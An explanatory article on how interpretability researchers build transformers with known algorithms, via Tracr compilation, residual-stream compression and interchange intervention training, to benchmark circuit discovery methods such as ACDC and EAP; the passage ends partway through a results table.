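# Training neural networks to implement known algorithms with natural-looking weights

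## Why researchers build networks whose algorithm is already known

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a neural network's weights and internal activity, which algorithm the network runs. Researchers have developed many methods for this, some of them automatic. The obvious way to test a method is to run it on a network whose algorithm is already known and check whether it finds that algorithm. Ordinary training does not supply such networks. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error on a task, which produces a network that does the task but no description of how. Researchers therefore build test networks. Some write the weights directly from a program. Others train a network under extra constraints that push it into running an algorithm they chose beforehand, and the resulting weights look much more like those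 of an ordinary network.

### Inside a transformer

The test networks discussed most are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The residual stream at each token position starts as this vector, and every later part of the network adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers pass information through it.

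Two kinds of component read from the stream and write to it. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. If we leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

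where $h$ is the stream and $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the sum of what the layer's heads put out. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research has been done, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

Components only add to the stream, so each component's input is a sum of the outputs of earlier ones. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output enters another's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 such edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is the subset of components and edges that carries out a given task.

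Researchers divide the information inside heads and MLP blocks into smaller pieces called features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in that space. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the network stored all five in a pentagon, with some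 interference between them. Superposition is one reason why a single neuron in a trained network often responds to several unrelated things.

### Swapping one activation for another

To find out whether a component matters for a task, researchers change its output and check whether the network's answer changes. For example, they might test the claim that one head in a small network that adds three digits carries the sum of the first two. They run the network on 4, 5, 9 (the source input) and record the head's output. Then they run it on 1, 2, 3 (the base input), but replace the head's output with the recorded one. If the claim is right, the network should answer 12, which is the 9 from the head plus the 3 from the base input. An answer of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference, and an answer of 18 would suggest that the head carries the sum of all three digits.

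This is an interchange intervention, also called resample ablation or activation patching. Zero ablation and mean ablation are blunter ways to remove a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results when they used zero ablation on GPT-2 small. Their explanation is that zero is an arbitrary value, while later components may depend on the average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies from input to input.

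Some researchers also object to replacing activations with their means, because the network may never produce the average activation. Hanna and colleagues share the worry about zeros but think means are a reasonable substitute for swaps in practice. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier work in which changing the type of ablation reversed the ranking of the methods being compared.

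### What a circuit discovery method takes in and returns

Trying every edge by hand is slow, so there are now algorithms that search for the circuit. A circuit discovery method typically takes in a network drawn as a graph, a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt that does not, and a number that measures how strongly the behaviour shows. It returns a subgraph, or a score for each edge from which one can cut a subgraph. Four methods come up again and again:

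- ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works backwards from the output and deletes every edge whose corruption changes the result by less than a set threshold.
- Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, devised to locate linguistic knowledge and Conmy and colleagues adapted to circuits, uses gradient descent to learn a mask that keeps the behaviour while switching off as many parts as possible.
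- Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of corrupting every edge at once, by multiplying the change in the edge's activation by the gradient of the measured quantity.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, averages that gradient over several blends of the corrupted and the clean input, so that an edge still gets credit if the gradient at the clean input happens to be zero.

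EAP takes less compute than ACDC because it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, while ACDC needs a new forward pass for each edge it tests. But EAP is less accurate, because a gradient describes only small changes and a corruption can be large. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with the true effects of patching on one small model and found fairly weak agreement ($R^2 = 0.27$).

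Researchers need an answer key, a list of the edges that really belong to the circuit, to compute a method's AUROC, which measures how well the method separates those edges from the rest. Each method has a setting that controls how many edges it keeps: the threshold in ACDC, the strength of the sparsity penalty in subnetwork probing, and the number of top-scoring edges in EAP. At each value of this setting, researchers calculate the share of true edges that the method keeps and the share of other edges that it keeps by mistake. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. For a method that scores every edge, this equals the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

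### Why a language model cannot supply the answer key

For some years the answer keys came from circuits that people had found by hand, the best known of which performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of over 100,000 such sentences. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. In outline, some heads detect that John occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and heads called name movers copy the remaining name.

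When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the heads outside this circuit, the logit difference between the two names stayed at 87% of its original size. The circuit did less well on harder tests. Knocking out all the name movers lowered the difference by only 5%, because previously inactive heads took over. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit and the full model by very different amounts, and found some for which the discrepancy reached 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit probably leaves out relevant parts of the model. A smaller circuit without the backup heads reproduced the behaviour about as well as the full one, so they could not have chosen between the two circuits on that test alone. They also left the MLP blocks intact throughout, though the model cannot do the task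 without any of the MLPs after the first layer.

This work is careful, but its result is still a hypothesis. If a discovery method returns an edge that is missing from the list, either the method or the people who made the list made a mistake, and examining GPT-2 small can't settle which. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC against the IOI circuit and others like it, and they warned that their "ground-truth" probably includes superfluous edges and misses important ones. Syed and colleagues give a similar warning about their own scores. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because people found these circuits largely by patching activations, which ACDC automates. A good score may therefore partly reflect the shared procedure.

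Researchers could skip the comparison with a known answer and test only whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. Hanna and colleagues make a good case that this is the better test. In their experiments, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both shared most of their nodes with hand-found circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. However, a model may have more than one faithful circuit for the same behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, a family of open language models, on a single copying task, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found in only one condition also worked in the others, and in every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered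 at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They interpret this to mean that a discovery method finds one of many subgraphs that perform equally well. If this holds generally, a pretrained model may not have a single list of edges to score circuits against.

### Certainty against resemblance

Choosing the algorithm in advance avoids this problem, but it makes the network less like the ones people want to understand. Four kinds of network make this trade-off to different degrees.

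| Network | What researchers know about its algorithm | Resemblance to a pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled model | All of it, since a compiler wrote the weights from a program | Very low |
| Model with a planted circuit | They chose it, and they run interventions to check that training put it there | Learned weights, but a small network that usually does one task |
| Ordinarily trained model | The inputs and outputs, unless someone reverse-engineers the rest | Learned weights with no constraint on them, but equally small and narrow |
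| Pretrained language model | Hypotheses about particular behaviours | Complete |

The usual compiler is Tracr, which turns short programs into working transformers. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *INTERPBENCH* that these transformers are unsuitable for tuning discovery methods because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. Conmy and colleagues had already seen a related problem on two compiled models, where ACDC did poorly with interchange interventions but recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold with zero ablation. Somebody who tested only on compiled models would conclude that zero ablation is the right choice and would then use it on GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found it noisy.

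Gupta and colleagues instead use strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which trains a network to match a chosen program under swaps like the one in the adding example and penalises any influence from outside the planted circuit. Their InterpBench suite contains 86 transformers made this way. On its 16 main models, they could distinguish the performance of ACDC from that of subnetwork probing, which comparisons on hand-found circuits had not clearly done. SIIT gives somewhat less certainty than a compiler, because the evidence that the circuit is where it should be and that nothing else contributes comes from tests with a finite set of inputs and particular kinds of intervention.

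How realistic such a model is depends on what it is compared with. Gupta and colleagues compare theirs with "natural" transformers, which are small networks trained in the ordinary way on the same toy tasks. A close match shows that building in the circuit has not left the weights looking like a compiler's output. But we can infer little from it about a pretrained language model, which does many things at once. Gupta and colleagues describe their models as very small, with one circuit each, and warn that results may not carry over to larger ones. They still regard the suite as a worst-case check, arguing that a method that fails here will not give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model.

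That argument seems hasty. A method can fail on these models because of how they were trained. Gupta and colleagues suspect this happened with plain EAP and subnetwork probing, which both depend on gradients that turned out to be very small in SIIT models. Success is also hard to interpret, since a method that finds an easy circuit in a small network may fail in a large one.

Researchers need to decide how to measure the resemblance between networks with planted circuits and ordinary networks, since the weights could match while the activations or the responses to interventions might not. They also need to find out whether the resemblance is close enough that a method's score on networks with planted circuits predicts how well it will do on a pretrained language model.

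## Compiling a program into weights, and how the result differs from a trained network

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small language, into transformer weights that carry them out. Most differences between these weights and learned ones come from particular steps of the compilation.

### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* and chose its operations to match what the parts of a transformer can do. RASP's basic objects are sequence operations, or s-ops, which are functions that take an input sequence and return a sequence of the same length. Two s-ops are built in. On the input "hello", `tokens` returns [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` returns [0, 1, 2, 3, 4].

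One of the two ways programmers can build a new s-op is to apply an elementwise operation, which changes each position separately, as an MLP block does. For example, `3*indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12].

To move information between positions, a program uses `select` and then `aggregate`. `select` compares two s-ops, the keys and the queries, and returns a selector: a matrix with a row for each query and a column for each key, which contains a 1 wherever the pair meets a chosen condition. `aggregate` then averages a third s-op over the selected positions in each row. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the condition "key < query", the first row selects one position, the second row two and the third row all three:

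$$\mathrm{aggregate}\left(\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{bmatrix},\ [10, 20, 30]\right) = [10, 15, 20].$$

An attention head does much the same thing. It gives each position a set of weights over the other positions (its attention pattern) and outputs the weighted average of the values at those positions. The selector corresponds to the attention pattern, and `aggregate` computes the average. But a real head can weight positions unevenly, while a selector can only include a position or leave it out.

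Weiss and colleagues could work out from a program how many layers and heads a transformer would need, but they trained the weights rather than computing them from the program. They trained ordinary transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. The best run exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven of them, but the attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one. For sorting, a network with one layer fewer than the program needs did as well. It seems to have counted how often each token occurs and worked out the sorted order from the counts. So training a network of the right size on the right task is not enough to get the intended algorithm.

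### Tracr's six steps

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) supplied the missing weights in *Tracr*. The programmer must specify how the network should represent each s-op. A categorical s-op gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others (a one-hot vector). A numerical s-op gets one dimension, which holds the number.

1. Tracr traces the program into a graph, with a node for each operation and `tokens` and `indices` as the starting points.
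2. It works out which values each s-op can take. There are finitely many, because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed in advance.
3. It translates each node separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that every block comes after the ones it depends on. It uses rules of thumb for this, and the network sometimes ends up deeper than necessary.
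5. It builds the residual stream by placing the s-ops side by side, each in dimensions that no other s-op uses at any layer.
6. It merges blocks that run in parallel and writes out the final weight matrices.

The attention heads need some care, because a RASP selector may select nothing in a given row, while the weights in a real attention pattern always add up to 1. Tracr therefore puts a special token at the start of every input for heads to fall back on. Let $\tilde{W}_{QK}$ be the matrix that gives a score of 1 to each selected pair of positions and 0 to every other pair. The head then uses

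$$W_{QK} = 100\,\bigl(\tilde{W}_{QK} + \beta\, x_{\text{one}}\, x_{\text{start}}^{\top}\bigr),$$

where the second term adds $\beta$ to the score of the start token. With $\beta = \tfrac12$, selected positions score 100, the start token 50 and the rest 0. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so the selected positions share practically all the weight equally. If there are none, the start token gets it.

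### The frac_prevs program

The standard example is `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Lindner and colleagues compile it for inputs of up to five positions, including the start token. The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Six hold the token (a, b, c, x, the start token and a padding token) and five hold the position. Another, `one`, always contains 1, which later blocks use as a constant. The last two hold the numerical variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input x, a, c, x, the layers write the following values (the table omits the start token's position).

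| Layer | What it writes | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | a 1 in one token dimension | `tokens:x` | `tokens:a` | `tokens:c` | `tokens:x` |
| Embedding | a 1 in one position dimension | `indices:0` | `indices:1` | `indices:2` | `indices:3` |
| Embedding | `one` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention 1 | nothing | | | | |
| MLP 1 | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
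| MLP 2 | nothing | | | | |

At the position of "c", for instance, the head in the second attention layer selects positions 0, 1 and 2 and gives each a weight of one third. It reads 1, 0 and 0 from their `is_x` dimensions and writes the average, 1/3, into `frac_prevs`. The output layer then reads the answer from that dimension.

### Where the unnatural structure comes from

The two idle layers result from step 4. Attention comes before the MLP in each transformer block, but this program has to run an MLP before attention. Tracr therefore adds an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end, both with all their weights set to zero.

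The other zeros come mostly from giving each variable its own dimensions. After the last layer, the stream at "a" contains four nonzero numbers out of 14. The working head only copies `is_x` into `frac_prevs`, so the 14 × 14 matrix that describes what it moves needs just one nonzero entry. Tracr reserves each variable's dimensions through the whole network, even if only one layer uses them. Variables never overlap, which rules out superposition, and anyone can read a variable's value directly from the stream. Rotating the whole stream would hide the values from a casual reader, as Lindner and colleagues point out, but the variables would remain orthogonal.

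The MLP blocks work as lookup tables. For a function of two categorical variables, the first part of the block has a unit for every pair of values, and the second part looks up the answer for that pair. Two variables with 10 values each need 100 units, and the table quickly becomes unmanageable when programs chain such functions. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) compiled about 533,000 random programs for *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. They discarded any program with more than two of these operations because compilation could take several minutes instead of less than a second.

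Compiled models also lack layer normalisation, which rescales the stream at each position according to its overall size. This rescaling would turn a 1 in `is_x` into a different number depending on the rest of the stream, so the hand-computed weights would no longer work. Sah (2026) adds in *A CPU Inside an LLM* that Tracr relies on bias terms in the MLPs and on absolute position codes, which many current language models do not have. In these models, the layer normalisation factor can vary more than 250-fold.

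Some of these differences matter more for one comparison than for the other. A small network trained on the same toy task can do without layer normalisation too, and it may not need superposition either: Gupta and colleagues remark that their own single-task models have too few features to show it. What sets a compiled model apart from such a network is chiefly the zeros, the idle layers and the neat alignment of variables with dimensions. Against a pretrained language model, all the differences count. (Gupta and colleagues have also measured how far apart compiled and ordinarily trained weights are.)

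Thurnherr and Riesen's experiment gives an idea of how regular compiled weights are. They trained a transformer to read the weights of a compiled model and write out its RASP program. On 1,000 new models, 73% of the programs it wrote computed the right function, and 26% were identical to the original. Some of this may be recall, since about 60% of the programs they sampled computed the same function as another program in the dataset. Even so, I would not expect a similar method to work on learned weights without much more effort. Thurnherr and Riesen list the difference between sparse compiled weights and dense learned ones as an obstacle.

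An interpretability method could exploit this regularity and score well for the wrong reasons, so Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. The meaning of a failure is less clear. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), who present a collection of 121 compiled models in *TracrBench*, argue that any method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. But Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some methods may rely on features that only real models have, and I think they are right, because ACDC has trouble with interchange interventions on compiled models.

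### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues also made the first attempt at more realistic compiled models. They compressed the $D$-dimensional residual stream to $d$ dimensions using a learned $D \times d$ matrix $W$, which all layers share. $W$ compresses each component's output before it is added to the stream, and $W^\top$ expands the stream back to $D$ dimensions when a component reads from it. The compiled weights stay frozen while $W$ is trained.

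Gradient descent then adjusts $W$ to minimise, on average over inputs $x$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \mathrm{loss}\bigl(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\bigr) + \sum_i \bigl(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\bigr)^2,$$

where $f$ is the compiled model's output, $h_i$ is the output of its layer $i$, and the hats mark the same quantities in the compressed model. The first term is cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones. It rewards the right answer, while the second term is there to keep the computation the same along the way. Both have equal weight, though other weightings gave similar results. Training took 300,000 steps, which is between one and four hours on two processor cores.

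On `frac_prevs`, the stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to six with essentially no loss of performance, and the error grew only below six. Because the original variables are known, Lindner and colleagues could see where each one went. With eight dimensions, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept their own dimensions, while the dimensions for the tokens a, b and c, which the task does not need, disappeared. The position variables ended up in overlapping directions. This is the kind of superposition seen in toy models, and it makes sense here because only one position variable is active at a time. `is_x` and `tokens:x` also shared some space, presumably because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not single out the variables that matter for the task.

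The second test was `sort_unique`, which sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each token, the program counts how many tokens are smaller, stores the count as a target position, and uses a second attention layer to move the token there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model (1 would mean they point in the same direction).

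Lindner and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the target position. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, but the compressed model seemed to use a single dimension whose size gives the position. Training still produced a different encoding, even though the layer weights were frozen and the loss penalised every departure from the original layer outputs. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback, because the compiler's labels no longer describe the compressed model exactly.

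Cosine similarity is a rather poor test of whether two networks run the same algorithm, though. Dropping a variable that the task never uses also lowers the similarity, without harming the algorithm. A high similarity would not prove much either, since it does not show which parts of the stream the output depends on. Lindner and colleagues found out what had happened only by inspecting the layers one by one.

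Gupta and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that compression doesn't change the model's structure, so components that are entirely zero stay zero. For example, the first attention layer and the last MLP of `frac_prevs` output only zeros, and compressing zeros gives zeros, so they do nothing however small the residual stream gets.

Compression does not make the working components fully natural either. If $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that describes what a head moves, the compressed model in effect uses $W^\top W_{OV} W$. Every entry of this matrix can be nonzero, but its rank (the number of independent directions it can transmit) is no higher than that of $W_{OV}$. For the head in `frac_prevs`, the rank is one. Thurnherr and Scheurer mention both rank and sparsity as ways in which compiled weights differ from learned ones, and compression can help only with sparsity.

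Lindner and colleagues could have given each layer its own projection or trained the other weights as well. They recognised that this might make the models more realistic but would enforce the original computation less strictly. Given what happened with `sort_unique`, allowing more freedom without a better check on the algorithm would probably have made the models less reliable as an answer key.

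### Later compilers

None of the later compilers produces more natural weights, and most were not meant to. The best known is ALTA, introduced in *ALTA: Compiler-Based Analysis of Transformers* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024). It supports loops by using the same weights in every layer, and it replaces Tracr's full lookup tables with a list of only the rules that the program needs. Its program for SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, therefore needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its MLP, even though its variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values. The program can also need up to 512 layers. ALTA still uses one-hot vectors and leaves out layer normalisation, and Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that its models may not resemble learned ones.

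In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) compile a different language into a modified transformer that has only attention layers, again with weights set by design. Sah's compiler writes arithmetic circuits into pretrained language models. Most of the resulting network is natural, but the circuit sits in dimensions added for it, and its weights are as sparse and neatly aligned as Tracr's.

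The alternative is to let gradient descent find the weights and use the program to guide it. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues tried a simple version on three of their harder tasks, adding a penalty for the difference between the network's attention patterns and the program's. The networks reached over 99% accuracy with patterns similar to the intended ones. Shaw and colleagues recorded every variable at every step of an ALTA program, then trained the MLP to reproduce these values. This specifies the computation in much more detail, but it also makes the network copy the compiler's one-hot vectors. They also compiled the remaining weights rather than training them.

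Weiss and colleagues' penalty constrains the network's representations much less. But it only controls where the heads attend, so a head can attend to all the right positions while the information it moves has no effect on the answer.

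## Interchange intervention training

Interchange interventions test whether the information a component carries affects the answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) turned them into a training method called interchange intervention training (IIT). Researchers swap activations between two inputs, use the known algorithm to work out what the answer should now be, and train the network to give that answer.

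### Two models and a map between them

The researcher supplies a high-level model $H$, a small program or causal graph made up of variables, each with a rule for computing it from the others. The low-level model $N_\theta$ is a neural network with weights $\theta$ that takes the same inputs. An alignment map $\Pi$ assigns to each intermediate variable $V$ of the program a set of network activations $\Pi(V)$, such as the output of one attention head or a block of neurons. A fixed function $\kappa$, usually the choice of the highest logit, turns the network's output into an answer that can be compared with the program's.

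A single definition of an interchange intervention covers both models. For a model $M$, a base input $b$, a source input $s$ and a variable (or set of variables) $V$,

$$\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V) = M_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b),$$

where $V(s)$ is the value that $V$ takes when $M$ runs on $s$. This is the output of $M$ on the base input, with $V$ held at its value from the source input.

The earlier example of adding three digits comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which used swaps only to analyse networks after training. The program computes $S = a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, replacing the base's $S$ with the source's changes the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

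### The loss and its gradients

Suppose we want one part of a network, $\Pi(S)$, to play the role of $S$. A training step on the pair above goes as follows:

1. Run the program on the base input with $S$ set to its source value. The result, 12, is the label.
2. Run the network on the source input and keep the activations at $\Pi(S)$.
3. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite the activations at $\Pi(S)$ with the ones from step 2.
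4. Compare the output with 12 and adjust the weights to reduce the error.

Summed over pairs of inputs, the loss for a variable $V$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}}(\theta) = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\bigl(\mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, s, V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\bigr),$$

where Loss is typically cross-entropy. A program with several intermediate variables gets one such term for each. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the term is an ordinary training example. Researchers often add the ordinary task loss separately as well, with its own weight.

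The gradient flows backwards from the output, as in normal training, until it reaches the swapped activations. Their gradient continues into the source run, where they were computed, and changes the weights that produced them from 4 and 5. The rest of the gradient continues into the base run, where it changes how the network handles the 3. Both runs use the same weights, so a weight below the swap can receive gradient from both in one step. If we treated the recorded activations as constants, the later layers could learn to read whatever happened to be at $\Pi(S)$, but the loss would not directly train the earlier layers to store the sum there. In *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a software library for interventions on networks, IIT amounts to running the usual swap with the model's gradients switched on.

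The loss does not include the number 9, so the network may represent the sum in any form that the later layers respond to correctly. Shaw and colleagues' training on ALTA programs did not allow this freedom, which is the main reason to hope that a circuit planted with IIT will have natural-looking weights.

### A network with the right answers and the wrong structure

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

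$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.$$

The answer is "true" if $o > 0$. This is correct for all four input combinations. The program has two intermediate variables, $V_1$ and $V_2$, which copy the first and second inputs, and it outputs $V_1 \wedge V_2$. The alignment map pairs $V_1$ with $h_1$ and $V_2$ with $h_2$.

Swapping $V_1$ from the source (true, false) into the base (false, true) makes both variables in the program true, so the program outputs "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.45 and $h_2$ stays at 0.5, so $o = -0.05$ and the network outputs "false". No ordinary input puts the network in this state. On (true, true), the network exceeds the threshold only because each unit also receives 0.05 from the input meant for the other unit.

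Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two models agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, s, V) = \kappa\bigl(\mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, so there are 32 swaps for the two variables together. The network gets six of them wrong, which gives an IIA of 81.25%. That is less impressive than it looks. Only eight of the 32 swaps change the correct answer, so a network that ignored every swap would score 75%.

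A single update on the failed pair fixes all six errors. The gradient through the source run raises the $x_1$-to-$h_1$ weight from 0.45 to 0.5012, and the gradient through the base run raises the $x_2$-to-$h_2$ weight from 0.5 to 0.5512. The two weights of 0.05 don't change, and the bias and output weights shift slightly. The network still gives the same four answers to ordinary inputs, but its IIA is now 100%.

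### What zero loss guarantees

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. By this they mean that for all inputs $b$ and $s$,

$$\mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, s, V) = \kappa\bigl(\mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\bigr).$$

The two-line proof assumes that the loss on a single pair is never negative and is zero only if the two answers match. If the losses over all pairs sum to zero, each loss must be zero, so the answers match on every pair.

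The converse does not hold, since the AND network satisfies the condition after one update while its loss is still positive. With finite logits, cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, because the network always gives the wrong answers some probability. IIA is therefore the better measure in practice, since it is 100% over all pairs exactly when the condition holds. Training with IIT aims to make interventions have analogous effects in the two models, but it does not guarantee this until the condition holds. *CAuSE* (2025), which uses IIT to explain the decisions of multimodal classifiers, describes the method as guaranteeing these effects, which is too strong.

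Even then, the condition covers only interventions on one variable at a time, with the program and the network computing everything else as usual. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines interchange interventions more broadly, so that several variables can take their values from different source inputs at once. A network could pass every single-variable swap and still fail when several variables are swapped together, for example if some other component disrupts the output whenever two aligned locations both hold values different from those the base input produces.

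The swapped values must also come from real inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls agreement under swaps interchange abstraction. It distinguishes this from the stronger constructive abstraction, which requires the models to agree for any values written into the aligned activations. Geiger and colleagues use the stronger term for their condition. The difference is partly a matter of definition, because *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a longer treatment of the theory, leaves the meaning of an activation undefined if no input produces it. But zero ablation and mean ablation can both write in such activations, so a network with a perfect IIA may still respond to them in ways the program does not predict.

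The adding example with digits from 0 to 9 has 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer can check them all. For most tasks this is impossible, so researchers check a sample. If the models agree on 10,000 randomly chosen pairs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.03% of all pairs. In the adding example, that would still allow about 300 failures. The estimate applies only to inputs from the distribution that the sample came from.

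A perfect IIA does not fully show what happens inside the aligned part, either. Suppose $\Pi(S)$ stores $a$ and $b$ separately and a later layer adds all three numbers. Swapping in the activations from (4, 5, 6) still gives 12, so this network passes every test for $S$. Geiger and colleagues found a similar case in a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". One part of the network matched the entailment variable with 100% IIA but held separate representations of the two words. In both cases the program is a correct abstraction, but it does not specify exactly where the network carries out each step.

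### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues developed IIT to make networks generalise better and easier to interpret. Researchers later used it to build test cases for interpretability methods. Geiger and colleagues compared IIT with standard training and with two other ways of using the same program. In multi-task training, a linear classifier learns to read each variable from the activations aligned with it, and the classifier's error also changes the network's weights. This puts the information in the right place without requiring the network to use it. In data augmentation, the program labels new examples made by recombining parts of old inputs.

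The first task was MNIST pointer-value retrieval. Each input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer (0–3 means top right, 4–6 bottom left and 7–9 bottom right). The training set leaves out certain digits at certain positions, so the top-right digit, for instance, is never 1, 2 or 3. Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, and aligned the four digits with the four quadrants of an early layer.

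| Training | Test accuracy | Test IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.01% | 96.64% |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 0.09% | 16.88% |

The last row matters most for interpreting the others. When Geiger and colleagues allowed swaps only between matching positions, the network reached 99.47% IIA on the training data but failed almost completely on the test data. In the successful version of IIT, a digit's activations can move to a different quadrant, so the later layers receive activations for a 2 at the top right even though no training image has one there. Data augmentation makes the same kind of change to the images themselves and does nearly as well. The improvement therefore seems to come largely from supplying the missing combinations. The last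 row also shows that nearly perfect IIA on one set of inputs can be a poor guide to performance on another.

In ReaSCAN, the network reads a command and a grid world and must produce the actions that bring an agent to the right object. The program extracts the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the target, and calculates its vertical and horizontal distance from the agent. Geiger and colleagues assigned each of these five variables a block of neurons in a network with a convolutional part for the grid and a recurrent part for the command. They tested the network on four kinds of examples missing from the training data. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs.

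| Training | New colour combination | New size combination | New direction | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98 | 41.67 | 0.00 | 5.72 |
| Multi-task | 76.91 | 39.46 | 0.00 | 9.05 |
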